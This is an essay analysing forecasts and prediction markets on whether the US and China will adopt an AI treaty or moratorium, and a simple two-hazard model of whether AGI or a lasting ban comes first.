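| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 2030, 2035, 2040 | 19%, 30%, 40% |
| US and China sign such a treaty | January 2025 | 2030, 2035, 2040 | 35%, 59%, 71% |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development, with enforcement | March 2026 | End of 2033 | 23% |
| US-China agreement that restricts frontier research to reduce extinction risk | March 2026 | End of 2026 | 6% |

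The two treaty forecasts for 2035 are 29 points apart. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, because a country can sign without ever ratifying, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Only 19 people had contributed to the higher forecast. The lower one had been fairly stable, since the same question on Metaculus stood at 20%, 30% and 37% in October 2024. A treaty that only required both countries to report their largest training runs would count for either forecast, so both are a poor guide to how likely a ban is.

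The Manifold question about a moratorium has much stricter criteria. The moratorium must include binding limits on frontier AI and real enforcement, such as inspections or sanctions. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to imposing it on everyone else. A ban in the United States alone wouldn't count. However, a moratorium of a few months would count, so the chance of a lasting one by 2034 should be lower than 23%.

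Only nine people had traded in that market. According to Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, the market's creator warned that many of his AI markets had little trading. The two Manifold prices are also hard to reconcile. Spread evenly over the time remaining, 6% by the end of 2026 is about 7% a year, while 23% by the end of 2033 is about 3% a year. Traders would have to believe that a deal is more likely per year under Trump than over the seven years that follow. This might be because a restriction on research is easier to agree on than a moratorium, but it is more likely that a market with ten traders can't price an unlikely event accurately.

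A forecast about treaties could also miss a halt reached without one. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI and had interviewed arms control negotiators, say that a treaty won't happen if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, which takes two-thirds of the senators voting. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after an AI incident with a death toll, and gives the example of a power cut that affects 93 million people for a month and kills two million.

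Harris overstates the legal obstacle, since Congress can approve some international agreements by simple majority, as it did with a 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. But his scenario is plausible, because two frightened leaders could order a halt within days and settle its legal form later. He also says that nobody can yet confidently confirm that China has stopped, so an emergency halt might collapse before it became a lasting one.

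There seems to be no forecast of a compute cap on its own. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a scenario in which the United States leads the world toward a treaty against training runs above about 10^28 operations. In that scenario, China is at least five years behind and hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4. Chinese developers have since passed GPT-4, so a forecast that relied on this scenario would need redoing.

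Forecasts of voluntary pauses have changed more in the past year than these forecasts of law. In June 2025, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that a leading lab would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026, according to Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024). A year later, traders gave a 13% chance that a major AI company would pause any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's two-week pause that August seems to qualify. By October 10, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training within the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Expectations can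 evidently change quickly after frightening incidents, but these prices are weak evidence about the chance of a ban, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

### AGI forecasts that assume no halt

Many forecasts of AGI leave out the possibility that governments will stop it. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He notes in a footnote that these estimates assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and "no international pause on AI research."

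Anyone estimating when AGI will actually arrive therefore has to adjust these dates. If there is a 10% chance that a halt would block AGI that would otherwise have arrived by 2034, the 50% chance of AGI by then falls to 45%. Prediction market prices don't need this adjustment. They already include the chance traders give to a halt, because the markets pay out on what happens.

Alexander's definition has no cost limit, unlike Barnett's, so AI might meet it some time before meeting Barnett's. It also depends on what AI can do, rather than how much it is used. He gives a 50% chance that AI will take more than ten years after AGI to do half of knowledge work jobs, so by his definition AGI could arrive in 2034 while most office workers still had their jobs. Manifold has a market on a different test, whether OpenAI will officially claim to have achieved AGI before 2027, and in March 2026 traders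 gave that a 12% chance.

His dates also imply that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2034, it would still have an even chance of arriving by 2045, or about 6% a year. AGI could therefore still arrive before a ban was adopted in the late 2030s.

Some forecasters explicitly treat a lasting ban and AGI as competing outcomes. They expect the yearly chance of AGI to be highest while computing power is growing fastest, and to fall once that growth slows in the 2030s. Meanwhile, attitudes have more time to turn against AI. Alexander also thinks longer timelines make a pause more likely, but neither he nor the others estimate by how much.

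The closest thing to a probability estimate is Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*. In September 2025, its traders gave 17% to an effective international moratorium, 33% to an "AI winter," 27% to benign superintelligence and 23% to something else. Excluding benign superintelligence raises the moratorium's share to 23% (17 of the remaining 73 points).

But this probability is conditional on humanity having survived, not on AGI having failed to arrive. The market's premise is that continued AI development would otherwise be catastrophic. "Something else" could include AGI that stops short of superintelligence. The market also excludes bans adopted after 2035, and someone asking about a long wait would mostly want to know about those.

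### A model of two rival events

The model below is an illustration with invented inputs. It assumes that whichever comes first, AGI or a lasting ban, prevents the other. Each has a yearly hazard, which is the rate at which it occurs if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.25 means about a 22% chance within a year, and a small hazard is almost equal to the chance within a year.

Since nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, the model allows for two possible worlds:

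| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 60% | 40% |
| Yearly hazard of AGI | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Yearly hazard of a ban | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without a ban, these inputs give a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2034 and 77% by the end of 2045. Alexander's figures are 50% and 75%, so the AGI inputs are fairly close to a real forecast. The ban hazard has less support. The price on Manifold implies about 3% a year, but that market would also count a temporary moratorium.

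If *a* is the hazard of AGI and *b* is the hazard of a ban, the chance that the ban comes first is *b*/(*a* + *b*). This is 0.02/0.27, or 7.4%, in the fast world and 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in the slow world. Weighting the two worlds puts today's chance of an eventual ban at 0.6 × 7.4% + 0.4 × 40%, or 20%.

Now let nine years pass, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035. The chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), which comes to 8.8% in the fast world and 63.8% in the slow one. It may help to imagine 10,000 possible histories:

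| By the end of 2035 | Fast world | Slow world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI came first | 5,066 | 870 | 5,936 |
| A ban came first | 405 | 580 | 985 |
| Neither | 528 | 2,551 | 3,079 |

(The fast and slow columns are each off by one because of rounding.)

The world is slow in 2,551 of the 3,079 histories with neither event, or 83%. A ban still has a 40% chance of coming first in those slow histories, and a 7.4% chance in the rest. The overall chance is therefore 0.83 × 40% + 0.17 × 7.4%, or 34%.

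The chance of a ban rose because nine years without AGI are good evidence that AGI is hard to build, which gives a ban more time to happen. The ban hazard is still 0.02, and the model doesn't assume that people have become more afraid of AI. Similarly, someone who has waited an hour for a bus that normally comes every ten minutes should suspect a problem with the service and expect to have more time to find a taxi.

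The chance of a ban rises only because we don't know which of the two worlds we are in. If everyone knew that the hazard of AGI was 0.10, the chance of a ban would start at 0.02/0.12, or 17%, and would still be 17% after nine years with neither event. Under uncertainty, the chance rises the longer neither event happens, but it can't exceed 40%, the chance in the slow world.

An eventual ban could also be a long way off. In the slow world, the first of the two events takes 20 years on average. If neither has happened by the end of 2035, the chance of a ban in the next ten years is only 14%. The other 20 percentage points of the chance of an eventual ban come from the years after 2045, when the assumption that nothing has changed since 2026 is hardest to believe.

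### "No AGI" and "neither AGI nor a ban"

The histories in which AGI has not arrived by 2035 include those in which a ban is the reason. There are 4,064 histories without AGI by then: 985 already have a ban, and 3,079 have had neither AGI nor a ban. A ban comes later in 1,059 (34%) of those 3,079, so 2,044 of the 4,064 histories (50%) get a ban at some point.

In the model, AGI makes a ban impossible, so none of the 2,044 histories with a ban has AGI by 2035. Learning that AGI hasn't arrived by then therefore rules out 5,936 of the 10,000 histories, but none of those with a ban. The share of histories with a ban rises from about 20% (2,044 of 10,000) to about 50% (2,044 of 4,064).

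The 50% estimate applies if we suppose today only that AGI hasn't arrived by 2035. A campaigner in 2035 will also know whether a ban exists, and if it doesn't, the relevant estimate is 34%. Using 50% in that case would make the campaign's prospects look much better than they are. The difference remains even when everyone knows how hard AGI is. With the known hazard of 0.10, learning only that AGI hasn't arrived raises the chance of a ban from 17% to 37%, but learning that neither AGI nor a ban has arrived doesn't raise it.

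Of the 4,064 histories without AGI, 24% already have a ban. The 23% derived from the Manifold market on survival is close to this only by coincidence, because the market has a different condition and the model's inputs are invented.

### If attitudes change after 2035

After 2035, job losses or incidents could raise the ban hazard, or failed warnings could lower it by making people complacent. If the hazard doubled to 0.04, a ban would have a 13.8% chance of coming first in the fast world (0.04/0.29) and a 57.1% chance in the slow one (0.04/0.07). Averaging these with the 2035 weights gives 50%. If the hazard instead halved to 0.01, the average would be 21%.

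| Yearly hazard of a ban after 2035 | Eventual ban, given neither event by 2035 | Eventual ban, given only no AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 62% |

In this model, the yearly chance of a ban would have to fall by slightly more than half by 2035 to bring the chance of an eventual ban back down to today's 20%. The figures that assume only that AGI has not arrived by 2035 change less, because they include bans passed before attitudes change.

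### Where the model could mislead

The model assumes **the same ban hazard in both worlds**. This is probably its most questionable assumption, since fast progress might frighten people more. Suppose the ban hazard were 0.05 in the fast world and 0.01 in the slow one. The chance of an eventual ban would again start at 20%, but would rise to only 24% after nine years with neither AGI nor a ban. This outcome would be evidence both that AGI is hard to build and that people seldom demand a ban. If Alexander is right that longer timelines make a pause more likely, the model instead understates the rise. Whether fast or slow progress makes a ban more likely matters more than the exact hazard of AGI.

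The calculation also holds the hazards constant, though in real politics they vary. Trump's veto may keep the chance of a ban close to zero until January 2029 unless there is a shock. Setting the ban hazard to zero for those two years lowers the starting chance from 20% to 18%. It doesn't affect the 34%, because it makes a ban equally unlikely in both worlds and so gives no evidence about which one is real. A shock could instead concentrate most of a decade's chance of a ban in a few weeks.

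The annual chance of AGI arriving might also fall, even in the fast world, if companies' computing power grows more slowly in the 2030s. A ban would then have more time than it has in the model.

**Repeal.** In the model, a ban lasts forever, but a legislature can repeal a real one or stop enforcing it. If bans ended this way at a hazard rate of 0.05 per year, 61% would last at least ten years, and the 34% chance of an eventual ban would become a 21% chance of one that lasts that long.

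Governments could still ban superintelligence after AGI arrives, perhaps with much more public support than they have now. Alexander gives even odds that at least four years will pass between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The model counts a ban during that period as a failure to ban AI, which is reasonable if the aim is to delay AGI but too pessimistic if the main aim is to prevent superintelligence.
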